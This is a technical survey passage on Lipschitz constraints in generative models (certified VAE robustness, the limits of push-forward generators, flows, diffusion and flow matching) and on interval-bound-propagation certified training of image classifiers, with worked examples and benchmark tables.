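Barrett and colleagues checked the certificates by using attacks to estimate the true radius for individual images. They started with a large radius, ran several maximum-damage attacks, and drew many reconstructions for each. They then lowered the radius until, under every attack, more than a fraction 1 − δ of the reconstructions stayed within r. The estimate was always larger than the certified radius, as it should be, and often much larger. They think this looseness may be unavoidable in a guarantee made before training.

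Some of the gap may come from weak attacks, since a stronger attack could succeed at a smaller radius. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that attacks on autoencoders often stall because weight matrices with singular values near zero shrink the gradient that the attacker follows. The search then settles on a weak perturbation. They obtained stronger attacks by maximizing the change in the output multiplied by the total change in the hidden layers, which keeps a usable gradient when the output's gradient fades. Orthonormal matrices have no singular values near zero, so this problem probably affects standard VAEs more than Lipschitz-VAEs.

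At every Lipschitz constant tested, the Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated radii on average than a standard VAE. As the constants shrank, the radii grew but the reconstructions got worse. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range at about 5 to 10, because reconstructions degrade too much below it and the model is only about as robust as a standard VAE above it.

The constraint also spreads the latent codes of a Lipschitz-VAE far beyond the prior, whereas a standard VAE keeps its codes close to it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a less steep decoder needs codes to be farther apart to distinguish inputs. With a = 5, two reconstructions at distance 10 need codes at least 2 apart, which is twice the standard deviation of the prior. The spreading makes it harder to generate new images, because many draws from the prior land where the decoder has had no training. It can also leave gaps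 between the codes of different inputs, so that points in between are not meaningful. Giving the Kullback–Leibler term more weight in the loss reduced the spreading.

Xu and colleagues later trained convolutional Lipschitz-VAEs on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the two restrictions together reduced accuracy. An ordinary VAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.0041 on clean images. The Lipschitz-VAEs had errors of 0.0083 and 0.0112 in the comparisons for ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255. Their own method, which needs neither restriction, had errors of 0.0049 and 0.0062.

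### What fixing the variance costs

Those errors don't show how much of the loss comes from the fixed variance. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) tested that restriction without any Lipschitz limit. They compared VAEs of identical architecture with learned and fixed encoder variance, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of a model's images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

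| Dataset | Encoder variance | Reconstructions | New images, one Gaussian | New images, ten Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | learned | 18.26 | 19.21 | 17.66 |
| MNIST | fixed | 15.15 | 33.79 | 17.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | learned | 57.94 | 106.37 | 103.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed | 37.74 | 94.75 | 86.64 |
| CelebA (faces) | learned | 39.12 | 48.12 | 45.52 |
| CelebA (faces) | fixed | 40.41 | 48.87 | 49.30 |

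Fixing the variance improved the reconstructions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made them slightly worse on CelebA. Only the new MNIST digits generated from a single Gaussian became much worse, and this drop in quality almost disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the codes after training and sampled from that. In their tests on VAEs that generate molecules, fixing the variance raised the share of syntactically valid results from 28% to 76%.

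Barrett and colleagues cite the work of Ghosh and colleagues as evidence that a fixed variance does little harm. The work only partly supports this, because Ghosh and colleagues could choose the variance to suit the model, whereas a certificate needs a small variance. For example, if the vector of standard deviations has a norm of 0.1 spread evenly over ten latent dimensions, the standard deviation in each is about 0.03, compared with 1 for the prior.

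In experiments on MNIST, Barrett and colleagues found that ‖σ‖ had little effect on the estimated radius compared with the Lipschitz constants. That result is about robustness, not reconstruction quality. Their formula gives the same pattern only when the constants are small. With r = 8 and δ = 0.5, raising ‖σ‖ from 0.06 to 0.25 lowers the certified radius from 0.225 to 0.203 if a = b = 5, but from 0.055 to 0.026 if a = b = 10.

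Fixing the variance may increase the certified radius more than the model's actual robustness. With a = b = 5, it raises the radius from 0.139 to 0.22 by ruling out attacks on the encoder's standard deviation. But Camuto and colleagues ran maximum-damage attacks on the mean, the standard deviation, and both at once, and found that nearly all the damage came through the mean. They tested 25 images per model on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

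### When more variance helps

In the Lipschitz-VAE's bounds, a larger variance always means a smaller certificate. An earlier result by Camuto and colleagues points the other way. For δ = 0.5, they prove that the robust radius is at least about

(smallest σᵢ) × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where p is the probability that a reconstruction of the clean input stays within r of the one decoded from the encoder mean. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the matrix of slopes of the encoder mean at that input. With a smallest deviation of 0.1, p = 0.98 and ‖J‖ = 5, the radius is about 0.041. If doubling the deviation lowers p only to 0.95, the radius grows to 0.066. With still more noise, p eventually falls to one half and the radius to zero.

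The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the decoder. Camuto and colleagues set no limit on its steepness, so its output may jump at some boundary in latent space. Noise then helps, because a small shift in the center of the noise changes the probability of crossing the boundary only gradually. Randomized smoothing works on the same principle. A decoder with a known Lipschitz constant can't jump, so its certificate doesn't need the noise.

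The formula of Camuto and colleagues is not a full certificate because it treats the encoder as linear near the input, ignores the attack's effect on the variance, and depends on quantities measurable only after training. Still, its prediction held up in their experiments on MNIST, where the estimated radius rose each time they added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviations.

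Camuto and Willetts (2022) showed in *Variational Autoencoders* that noise during training can also make the decoder less steep. The average squared reconstruction error under noise is the squared error of the average reconstruction plus the variance of the reconstructions around that average. If the decoder has slope m near a code, noise of standard deviation σ adds about m²σ² to the error. With a slope of 5, that is 0.25 for σ = 0.1 and 25 for σ = 1. Flattening the decoder therefore reduces the error more when the noise variance is larger.

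Camuto and Willetts describe this as a soft Lipschitz constraint. They trained small VAEs with a fixed encoder variance and estimated the decoders' Lipschitz constants. On a simple one-dimensional wave, the estimate was 17.9 at the smallest standard deviation they used, 5.2 at 0.5 and 2.2 at 1. On CIFAR-10, the estimate fell only from about 2,730 to 1,790. The flattening also removes detail, and at a standard deviation of 2 the reconstructed CelebA faces began to look alike.

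A soft constraint can't replace a hard one in a certificate. Camuto and Willetts's theorem gives only a lower bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and they acknowledge that certification would need an upper bound. The CIFAR-10 estimates of this constant are also far too large. With a = 1,790, r = 8 and δ = 0.5, the Lipschitz-VAE formula certifies nothing unless ‖σ‖ is below about 0.0016. The model with that decoder had 64 latent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, so its ‖σ‖ was 8.

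Smoothing thus requires a large variance and certification requires a small one, but the two variances can differ. Barrett and colleagues point out that their bound depends only on the variance used after training, so a designer can set it then. In principle, one could train a Lipschitz-constrained VAE with a lot of noise to flatten the decoder, then sample with little noise to get the certificate. The guarantee would still require the hard limits on a and b.

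## Generators that must separate distinct groups of data

A certificate requires a VAE's decoder to have a small Lipschitz constant, so the decoder can't jump from one kind of output to another. When it decodes random points from the prior, some of them must therefore produce something in between. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022), Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often this happens. Their results cover every push-forward model, which is any model that turns Gaussian noise into data with one pass through a deterministic network. This class includes VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and most normalizing flows, which use invertible networks. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the critic or discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated data from real data.

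### How much must land in the gap

Suppose the data form two groups a distance D = 10 apart with nothing in between, and a generator with Lipschitz constant L puts equal shares of its output in each. Two latent points whose outputs land in different groups must be at least D/L apart. A strip at least D/L wide therefore separates the latent regions that produce the two groups, and the generator maps every point in the strip into the gap.

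The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that such a strip can hold. Among all regions with a given probability under a standard Gaussian, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when it grows by a fixed distance in every direction. The best arrangement is therefore two half-spaces facing each other across a flat strip. With equal shares, the strip runs from −D/2L to D/2L, so the share of generated data in the gap is at least

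Φ(D/2L) − Φ(−D/2L),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is about 68% for L = 5, 38% for L = 10 and 4% for L = 100. A generator with one latent dimension achieves exactly these figures. For L = 5, it outputs −5 when z is below −1, 5 when z is above 1, and 5z in between.

Salmona and colleagues state the general result for any set A of outputs. If a share p of the generated data lies in A, then a share of at least Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(p)) lies within distance r of A. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but distances between images tend to grow with the number of pixels, and so does the L needed to separate them.

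The bound applies to sampling from the prior, because the prior puts probability everywhere, including in the strip. It doesn't apply to reconstruction, where the encoder can leave the strip empty by spreading its codes apart, as the encoders of Lipschitz-VAEs do.

### Bounds on the distance between distributions

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data have a share λ of at least ½ in one group and the rest in the other, Salmona and colleagues prove that

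total variation ≥ Φ(D/2L + Φ⁻¹(λ)) − λ.

For two equal groups at D = 10, this bound gives 34%, 19% and 2% for L = 5, 10 and 100 respectively. These figures are lower than the shares in the gap, partly because the bound also covers generators that split their output unevenly.

A generator with a small L can be closer to the data in total variation if it produces very little of one group than if it splits its output evenly. With L = 5, an even split has a total variation of 68% from the data. Moving the sloping part of the one-dimensional generator to the right, so that it runs from z = 0 to z = 2, gives the first group its full 50% and the second only 2.3%, which lowers the total variation to 47.7%.

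The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generated distribution from the data penalizes samples in the gap more heavily. If v is the share of the data in the gap and q is the smallest share that the generator can put there, the divergence is at least

q·log(q/v) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − v))

whenever q exceeds v. With 1% of the data in the gap and an even split, this is about 2.5 for L = 5 and 0.026 for L = 100. As v approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

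An exact match requires a far larger Lipschitz constant, though few applications need that precision. A generator that exactly reproduces two equal Gaussian groups with standard deviation σ and centers D apart needs a Lipschitz constant of at least σ·exp(D²/8σ²). For σ = 1 and D = 10, that is about 270,000, because the generator has to reproduce a density of about 0.0000015 midway between the centers.

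### What VAEs and GANs did in experiments

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When the centers were at −10 and 10, the VAE produced two groups but also many values between them. The GAN produced few values there but missed parts of the data, a common failure called mode collapse. The VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator had the same architecture, but the generator reached a much larger Lipschitz constant. Both models produced about as few values between the groups as their Lipschitz constants allowed.

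Larger networks and longer training helped less than expected. The VAE decoder's constant grew linearly with its depth and roughly logarithmically with training time, while the GAN became less stable. Skip connections didn't raise either model's constant. An exact match at this separation would require a constant of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The VAE's constant is probably low partly because training implicitly limits the decoder's slope, which agrees with Camuto and Willetts's finding that training noise flattens decoders.

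The image experiments used 10,000 noisy copies each of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7. Neither the VAE nor the GAN learned to generate such copies. Both did better on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST, where the two groups are less separated, although the VAE still produced intermediate shapes and the GAN covered too narrow a range. It is an open question whether natural images form well-separated groups. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the success of push-forward models on face photographs may mean that those images don't form such groups.

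### More than two groups

More groups create more boundaries in latent space, so more of the prior lies near a boundary. Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant L = 100 sends equal shares of its samples to m groups, all at least D = 10 apart. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to each group separately shows that at least 8.5% of samples must fall outside the groups for m = 10, 12.6% for m = 100 and 15.6% for m = 1,000. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound that grows at a similar rate, in proportion to √(log m).

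Issenhuth and colleagues also identify the best way to divide the latent space, using a theorem that Milman and Neeman published in 2022. If m is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions, the partition into m equal shares with the smallest boundary assigns each latent point to the nearest of m equidistant points. With three groups in two dimensions, the partition consists of three 120-degree sectors that meet at the origin. They prove that a generator with this partition is nearly optimal when the groups are all about equally far apart and L is large enough.

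Trained GANs partly approach this arrangement. Its boundaries are flat, so a linear classifier should predict an output's class from its latent point. Such a classifier was right for 90.4% of outputs from a GAN trained on MNIST and 70.7% from the better of two GANs trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 30.5%, but those GANs had 64 latent dimensions for 100 classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. As Issenhuth and colleagues widened a CIFAR-10 generator, the classifier's accuracy rose almost in step with precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. This correlation doesn't prove that the geometry causes the improvement, because a wider generator may also have a larger L.

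A designer can avoid the bound by changing the prior. Issenhuth and colleagues reject latent points near the boundaries during training and sampling, which leaves empty strips in the latent distribution and needs no increase in L. On CIFAR-10, this raised precision from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered recall, the share of real images that the generator can approximate, from 62.6% to 59.2%. A mixture of Gaussians, which Ghosh and colleagues fitted to VAE codes after training, can also reduce the probability of the strips.

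### Invertible flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network F that maps data to Gaussian noise. Running F backward generates data, and running it forward gives the exact probability density of any input. Many designs are bi-Lipschitz, with bounded Lipschitz constants for F and its inverse, to keep both directions numerically stable.

The limit on the inverse makes it hard to separate groups, as in any push-forward model. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) describes a second problem, which the limit on F causes for dense clusters. F has to spread such a cluster over a large part of the latent space, but if F has Lipschitz constant L₁, it maps a ball of radius R into a ball of radius L₁R, which holds at most L₁R/√π of the Gaussian's probability. Suppose 90% of the data lie in a ball of radius 0.1 and L₁ = 2. The flow can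 then give this ball a probability of at most about 11%, so the total variation distance between the data and the model is at least about 79%.

Increasing the scale of the latent Gaussian makes it easier to separate groups but harder to represent dense clusters, and decreasing it does the opposite, so changing the scale doesn't remove both problems. Vérine and colleagues discuss using mixtures of Gaussians as latent distributions, but note that they are hard to train and that no efficient method exists for choosing the number of components.

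These limits come from a fixed cap on the constants. Schönlieb and Iske (2026) prove in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that bi-Lipschitz maps can approximate any probability density to any accuracy if their constants may grow with that accuracy. To illustrate this, they trained flows with 100 residual blocks on two-dimensional data. The cap in the table limits the Lipschitz constant of what each block adds to its input. The error is the total absolute difference between the true and learned densities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

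| Data | Cap 0.1 | Cap 0.25 | Cap 0.5 | Cap 0.75 | Cap 0.95 | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians in a ring | 0.881 | 0.151 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| Separate squares | 0.595 | 0.354 | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.159 |
| Two moons | 0.376 | 0.126 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Concentric rings | 0.722 | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.061 |

The separate squares, which have sharp edges and empty space between them, were the hardest target at every cap of 0.25 or higher. On the two moons, the error was lowest at a cap of 0.5, so loosening the constraint doesn't always help. The caps also allow much larger Lipschitz constants than training seems to use. With a cap of 0.1, the inverse of 100 blocks could have a constant as high as 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, yet these flows fitted every target poorly.

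### Why diffusion models escape the limit

Diffusion models add noise to the data in many small steps until only Gaussian noise is left, and learn to reverse the process. The network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points toward more probable data. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and repeatedly moves it along the estimated score, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. The sampler that Salmona and colleagues used runs the network 1,000 times per sample.

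The score can be far less steep than a generator that produces the same distribution in one pass. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centers at −10 and 10, the slope of the score never exceeds 99, compared with at least 5 × 10²¹ for an exact one-pass generator. Repeated steps make up the difference, since 1,000 steps that each stretch distances by only 1% together stretch them by a factor of about 21,000.

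In the one-dimensional experiment, the diffusion model left fewer samples between the groups than the GAN did, and its network had a smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator. The diffusion model also kept the two noisy digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions. Salmona and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of score-based models. Well inside an isolated group, the score is almost the same whether the group holds 10% or 90% of the data.

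The bound still holds for the complete sampling process, which is itself a map from Gaussian noise to data and has a very large Lipschitz constant. A small constant for the score network therefore wouldn't give a useful certificate for the process as a whole. (Randomized smoothing can use diffusion models as denoisers, but its certificates don't depend on their Lipschitz constants.)

Diffusion models can also generate samples in the gaps between groups, for a different reason. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on three narrow Gaussians with centers at 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviation 0.05. Among 100 million generated samples, some lay between neighboring groups, where there was no training data. At the midpoint between neighboring groups, the true score has a slope of about 39,600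 at zero noise. The network learned a smoother score, which doesn't push samples strongly enough toward either group.

Such samples became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps and greater distance between the groups. For a push-forward model with a fixed L, by contrast, the minimum rises with distance. Aithal and colleagues believe that the same effect explains some visible errors in generated images. Their model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also found a link between such errors and the smoothness of the learned score, and *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score between groups. Both papers suggest that too much smoothness can be harmful even in a model that doesn't need a steep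 network.

### Constraining the critic or the generator

Lipschitz constraints are nevertheless common in generative modeling because they make training more stable. In a GAN, their effect depends on whether the designer constrains the generator or the discriminator.

A Wasserstein GAN trains its critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real data. As in the tests of sorting networks, the critic must be at least approximately 1-Lipschitz. Suppose the generator puts all its samples at 0 and the data lie at 10. A 1-Lipschitz critic can rise steadily from 0 to 10, so its slope gives the generator a direction in which to move its samples. An unconstrained critic may learn a sharp step halfway between and be flat around the generated samples, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient.

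Constraining the critic doesn't limit the generator's steepness, so it doesn't affect the bounds on separating groups. In their one-dimensional experiment, Salmona and colleagues applied spectral normalization to the critic, and the generator still became steep. When they applied it to the generator instead, capping its Lipschitz constant at 1, the generator produced only one of the two groups. They then replaced the hard cap with a penalty that pushed the constant toward a target of 5, 15 or 25. At the higher targets, the generator began to produce both groups but also became more prone to mode collapse.

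GANs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2 also restrain their generators to stabilize training. Certifying generated outputs requires a reliable upper bound on the generator's Lipschitz constant, which a Lipschitz critic doesn't provide.

### Constraining a velocity field

Flow matching, a method related to diffusion, learns a velocity field that assigns a direction and speed to every point at every time from 0 to 1. To generate data, the model starts with Gaussian noise and follows these velocities to time 1. If the velocity field has Lipschitz constant K at every time, two points can end up at most e^K times as far apart as they started. Errors in the learned velocities can grow at a similar rate.

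Eguchi (2026), in *Statistical Inference via Generative Models*, tested this on a dataset with outliers. Eguchi moved each starting point slightly and measured the ratio of the endpoint's movement to the starting point's. With ordinary training, the ratio rose sharply near the outliers and exceeded 4 in some places, because the velocity field had become steep to fit them. With spectral normalization, the ratio stayed low everywhere. The experiment didn't measure how closely the generated distribution matched the data, so it doesn't show how much the constraint reduced accuracy. If the outliers were a small but genuine group, smoothing them away would be an error.

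Applying the gap formula to the complete flow, with L = e^K, gives an idea of how many samples must land between the groups. For two equal groups 10 apart, the share is at least 93% when K = 1, 7.3% when K = 4 and 1.0% when K = 6. A moderate limit on the velocity field therefore allows much better separation than the same limit on a one-pass generator, although the complete flow must be as steep as a one-pass generator that separates the groups equally well.

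A steep velocity field also takes more computation, because a large Lipschitz constant forces the sampler to take smaller time steps (*Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, 2026). No finite constant works for every data distribution, according to *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025), so a guarantee has to assume something about the data. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) notes that the constant may grow without limit as time approaches 1, and that earlier analyses assumed it stayed bounded. That paper instead analyzes a sampler that adds noise at each step and stops just before time 1.

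## Interval training: certified classifiers with ordinary layers

The image classifiers LipNeXt and AOL limit how steep the network can be at every input, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. Interval training drops this limit and uses ordinary convolutions and ReLU activations, with no cap on any layer's norm. Training only requires the correct class to keep the highest score near each training image. The proof comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range containing every score the network can produce for inputs within ε of a given image.

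### A box through two neurons

IBP describes a box of inputs by a center and a radius for each coordinate. A linear layer with weight matrix W and constant b turns a box with center c and radii r into one with center Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval, so an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 becomes one from 0 to 0.5.

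Take a classifier with two inputs, two classes and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let h₁ − h₂ be the gap between the correct class's score and its rival's. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.15, IBP gives:

- h₁ has center 0.8 and radius 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1;
- h₂ has center 0.4 and radius 0.3, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.7;
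- the gap lies between 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0.

The lower end is negative, so IBP can't certify the prediction, even though the prediction is stable. Both neurons stay positive throughout the box, so the gap equals 2x₂, which is always at least 0.1. A gap of −0.2 would require x₁ to be 0.45 to minimize h₁ and 0.75 to maximize h₂ at the same time. IBP doesn't rule this out because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't track that both depend on the same x₁.

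The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound gives the same radius as IBP here. Both weight matrices have an ∞-norm of 2, so the gap can change by at most 2 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.6. IBP is never looser than this bound, and it is tighter when some neurons output zero throughout the box, because those neurons add nothing to the radius.

The errors compound in deep networks. Müller, Eckert and colleagues found in *Certified Training* (2022) that most linear and convolutional layers enlarge a box by a factor of 10 to 100. A network's boxes are useful only if it has been trained for IBP.

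### The worst-case loss

IBP training works with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any input within ε can cause. It replaces the gap between the correct class and each rival i by its interval lower bound gᵢ and minimizes

log(1 + e^(−g₁) + e^(−g₂) + …).

The example has one rival class. The loss is 0.513 on the original input and 0.644 in the true worst case, where the gap is 0.1. The IBP loss, at a gap of −0.2, is 0.798. Training can lower the IBP loss by widening the gap or by changing the weights so that the box fits more tightly. Training usually starts with a tiny radius and raises it to ε over many passes through the data, because an untrained network's boxes are too wide to learn from.

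Tighter upper bounds have mostly not produced better networks so far, though they might be expected to. Müller and colleagues attribute this to optimization, since Jovanović and colleagues had shown that tighter bounds produce losses that are harder to minimize. The crudest bound therefore became standard, even though networks trained on it alone have low clean accuracy.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

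Part of the IBP loss penalizes score changes that no input can cause. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, reduces this part by propagating a smaller box. It runs an attack to find a point within ε of the input where the loss is high. It then centers a box of radius λε on that point, with λ between 0 and 1, moves the box inward if it extends beyond the original box of radius ε, and computes the IBP loss for the small box only.

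With λ = 0.2, the small box in the example has radius 0.03. The attack finds x₂ = 0.05, and the small box's center moves inward to (0.6, 0.08). IBP then gives a lower bound of 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04 on the gap. The resulting loss is 0.673, which is much closer to the true value of 0.644 than the full box's 0.798 is.

Shrinking the box narrows output intervals more than proportionally because most ReLU neurons in trained networks receive negative inputs. If a neuron's input has center −1 and radius 3, its output interval has width 2. Halving the radius reduces the width to 0.5.

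The SABR loss is unsound, meaning it may fall below the true worst-case loss. If the attack doesn't find the worst input, the small box may not contain it. Xu and colleagues have also tried training VAEs with these small boxes.

At λ = 0 SABR becomes adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it becomes IBP training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that this range matters more than the details of the method. They call a loss expressive if a single parameter α moves it continuously upward from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss, and they tested three very simple examples:

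- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the adversarial one and α on the IBP one;
- CC-IBP averages the score gaps and then computes the loss;
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses.

With α = 0.2, MTL-IBP gives 0.8 × 0.644 + 0.2 × 0.798 ≈ 0.675 in the two-neuron example, and CC-IBP gives 0.673, the same as SABR. After careful tuning, all of these methods performed about equally well on real images. The best α was around 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but 0.01 or less for MTL-IBP and CC-IBP at 2/255.

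De Palma and colleagues also compared training losses with the true worst case, as measured by a strong verifier. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the best networks at 2/255 came from losses that overestimated the worst case, and the best at 8/255 came from losses that underestimated it. These results contradict the assumption in earlier papers that the loss closest to the true worst case is best.

### Where the certificate comes from

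An unsound training loss can reduce the number of certified images, but it can't produce a false certificate, because a separate verifier checks the network after training. An image counts as certified only if the verifier proves that no other class can score highest anywhere within the full radius ε.

The strongest verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds, which track how neurons depend on the same inputs. In the two-neuron example, these bounds recover the gap 2x₂ and certify the prediction without branching. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, one whose input can be either positive or negative within ε, and treats the two cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten, but splitting k unstable neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases.

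Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to count unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The average share was 1.2% after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. This difference largely explains why verifiers fail to reach a result on adversarially trained networks.

The certified accuracy of networks trained with mixed losses depends heavily on the verifier. For one MTL-IBP network of De Palma and colleagues, linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, while branch and bound certified 63.24%. The extra certificates take a long time to compute. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that verifying its selected MTL-IBP networks at this radius took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and left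 the set of best trade-offs unchanged.

### Benchmark results

Earlier published comparisons mixed different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional architecture with each of the main methods, tuned them systematically and used one verifier for all of them. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

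| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training, clean | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

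Training for the guarantee lowers clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but by 37 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even with MTL-IBP. At that radius, the newer methods certify almost the same number of CIFAR-10 images as plain IBP.

These are ℓ∞ radii, so they aren't directly comparable with LipNeXt's ℓ2 results. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 0.43, about three times LipNeXt's smallest radius of 0.141. But an ℓ2 change of length 0.141 can fall on a single value and far exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, so neither set of perturbations contains the other.

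SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ by construction, allows a fair comparison with a built-in constraint. For large perturbations, building the constraint in still works better than training for it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, and the latter is about five points higher than that of any method in the table with similar clean accuracy. At 2/255, it reaches only 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, well behind SABR and MTL-IBP.

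Later work has improved the results mostly at small radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes an automated search over all the training settings jointly. The search produced a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and an MTL-IBP network with 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy listed was 35.35%, from plain IBP. Repeated training runs varied by up to half a point, so plain IBP is tied with the other methods there.

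Another line of work uses adversarially trained networks as teachers because they have higher clean accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a certifiable student to match the teacher's hidden features, the values just before the last layer. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's class probabilities instead, which in their comparison gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching features.

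Most of these percentages are somewhat too high because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the 2026 search used separate validation images, every trade-off it found on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was worse. The certificates for individual images remain valid, but a new set of images would probably yield fewer certificates.

### What interval training does to the weights

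Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, looked to the weights for the source of the accuracy loss. They define tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all outputs, divided by the radius that IBP computes, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the two-neuron example, the gap varies by 0.3 in either direction but IBP computes 0.6, so the tightness is 0.5.

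For two linear layers, they proved that IBP is exact on every box only if the paths from any one input to any one output all have the same sign. The example violates this condition because x₁ reaches the gap through h₁ with weight +1 and through h₂ with weight −1. These contributions cancel, but IBP adds their sizes.

The condition is very restrictive. If no weight is zero, the four paths from two inputs to two outputs through one hidden neuron use four weights, each twice. The product of the four path signs is therefore always positive, and any three signs determine the fourth. So a pair of layers with exact boxes can't compute x₁ + x₂ at one output and x₁ − x₂ at another. With d inputs and d outputs, a designer could choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

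Untrained networks are nowhere near this condition. Two random linear layers with 500 hidden neurons have a tightness of about 0.056, and the value falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues then measured small convolutional networks after training on CIFAR-10, using boxes small enough that no ReLU switches:

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
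| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2 | – | 0.001 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.803 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3 | – | 0.007 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 0.977 |

After IBP training at 8/255, the boxes are only about 2% wider than necessary, while in the adversarially trained network at 2/255 they are about a thousand times too wide. Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, which fits the idea that the sign condition uses up much of the network's capacity. The comparison can't prove this because the training methods also differ in other ways.

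At small radii, much of the tightness is unnecessary. Mao and colleagues found that among the *CTBENCH* networks for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the methods with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy. They found no such pattern at the larger radii, where carelessly cutting the regularization could reduce certified accuracy.

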